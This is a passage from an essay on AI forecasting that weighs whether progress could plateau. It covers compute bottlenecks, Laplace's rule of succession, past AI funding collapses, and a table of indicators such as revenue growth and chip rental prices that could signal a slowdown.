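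The most optimistic forecasters have also predicted too much progress on particular tests. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that in a forecasting contest for 2025, two of the project's members did worst on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, because they expected more progress than occurred. On Cybench, a hacking benchmark, AI beat the average forecast.

### Why a plateau is still possible

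Eighteen months of underestimates represent fewer independent errors than they seem to, because revenue, mathematics scores and time horizons all rose for overlapping reasons, such as more compute and better training for agents. A forecaster who missed those causes would have underestimated all three. Likewise, a shortage of one important input could make the same group of forecasts too high.

A trend can also stay steady until an input runs short. In 2025, developers were increasing the compute they used to train models to reason by about ten times a year, while total training compute grew about fourfold. Suppose reasoning training began with a tenth of the total. Its share would grow 2.5 times a year and reach the whole after about two and a half years. From then on, it could grow only fourfold a year, and no one could have predicted the change from its earlier growth alone. Hobbs and colleagues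 cite an estimate that reasoning training would reach this limit in 2026. AI progress didn't slow that year, so one trend can end while others continue.

A simple calculation shows how little a good run proves. Suppose that rapid progress has some fixed but unknown chance of ending each year, and that every value of that chance seemed equally likely at first. After n years without an ending, a rule that goes back to the mathematician Laplace gives:

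chance of ending within the next m years = m / (n + m + 1)

Developers began scaling up neural networks in earnest around 2012, about 14 years ago. The formula gives a 17% chance that this run of progress ends within three years and a 40% chance that it ends within ten. These figures depend only on how long progress has lasted, so more failed predictions of a stall would not change them.

The rule doesn't use anything people know about AI, so it is only a starting point. METR's review of Anthropic found no serious bottleneck likely within a year, which is a reason to put the chance below 17% for the near future. Continued progress looks less certain in the 2030s. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that electricity will start to limit the growth of training runs around 2030, and spending can't keep doubling for long after that unless the economy grows much faster. The appliedAI Institute's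 forecast ends in August 2029, just before those limits are expected, so a 5% chance of a plateau by then is compatible with a much higher chance in the following decade.

Stalls have happened before. Funding for AI collapsed in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s, after researchers had promised more than their methods could deliver. Hobbs and colleagues compare a slowdown to the history of antibiotics. Researchers discovered many between the 1940s and the 1960s, then fewer and fewer as they exhausted the ones their methods could easily find. A forecaster who extended the 1950s trend would have made accurate predictions for years and very inaccurate ones after that.

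### Early signs

In spring 2026 Todd listed several measurements to watch for signs of acceleration. Most of them would also help to detect a plateau.

| Measurement | Recent trend | What would suggest a plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Up about 15 points a year | Several major releases in a row that add little |
| Speed-up that AI gives programmers | The gain doubles about every five months | Newer models help no more than older ones |
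| Revenue of the leading developers | Up 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an 8-fold yearly rate in early 2026 | Growth fades even though chips are available |
| Price of renting chips | Up 30% in four months, after years of falling about 30% a year | Prices fall faster than better chips can explain |

Slowing revenue growth and falling chip prices can each give a false alarm. Revenue growth could slow because companies cut prices to compete, and chip prices could drop because many new data centres opened at once. Seeing both together would be more convincing evidence of a plateau. If AI stopped improving, customers would have less reason to spend more each year, developers would need fewer extra chips, and both figures should weaken within months of each other.

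One of Todd's indicators shows why relying on a single result is risky. He estimated that Claude Mythos Preview should manage six-hour tasks with 80% success, which would have been six months of progress in two months, and called this a key thing to watch. In May, METR measured about half that. METR's review in November found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but someone watching only this number would have concluded that nothing unusual was happening there.

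A slowdown also takes time to detect. If the capabilities index normally rises by 15 points a year and its growth suddenly halved, the best model would be less than four points below the old trend after six months. A single strong or weak release could hide or create a gap that small. Observers would probably need a year or more to recognise even a large slowdown, and longer to tell it from a plateau.

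Construction plans could give an earlier warning. The appliedAI Institute says a data centre takes two to four years to go from decision to operation. If companies cancelled many of their orders in 2027, the supply of chips would keep growing for a while as earlier projects opened, and the full effect on training would come around 2029 to 2031. A fall in orders would make slower progress more likely, but it would not show that AI had reached a technical limit, since interest rates or local opposition could also cause the fall.

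Few of these signs would reveal that a superintelligence was running out of discoveries. It would have passed the benchmarks long before, and there would be no human programmers left as a baseline for measuring its speed-up. Observers could instead track yearly changes in measures that need no comparison with people, such as the compute needed to run the same system or the energy a chip uses per operation. If those figures stopped improving while the system devoted increasing effort to them, it would be running short of innovations in at least those fields.
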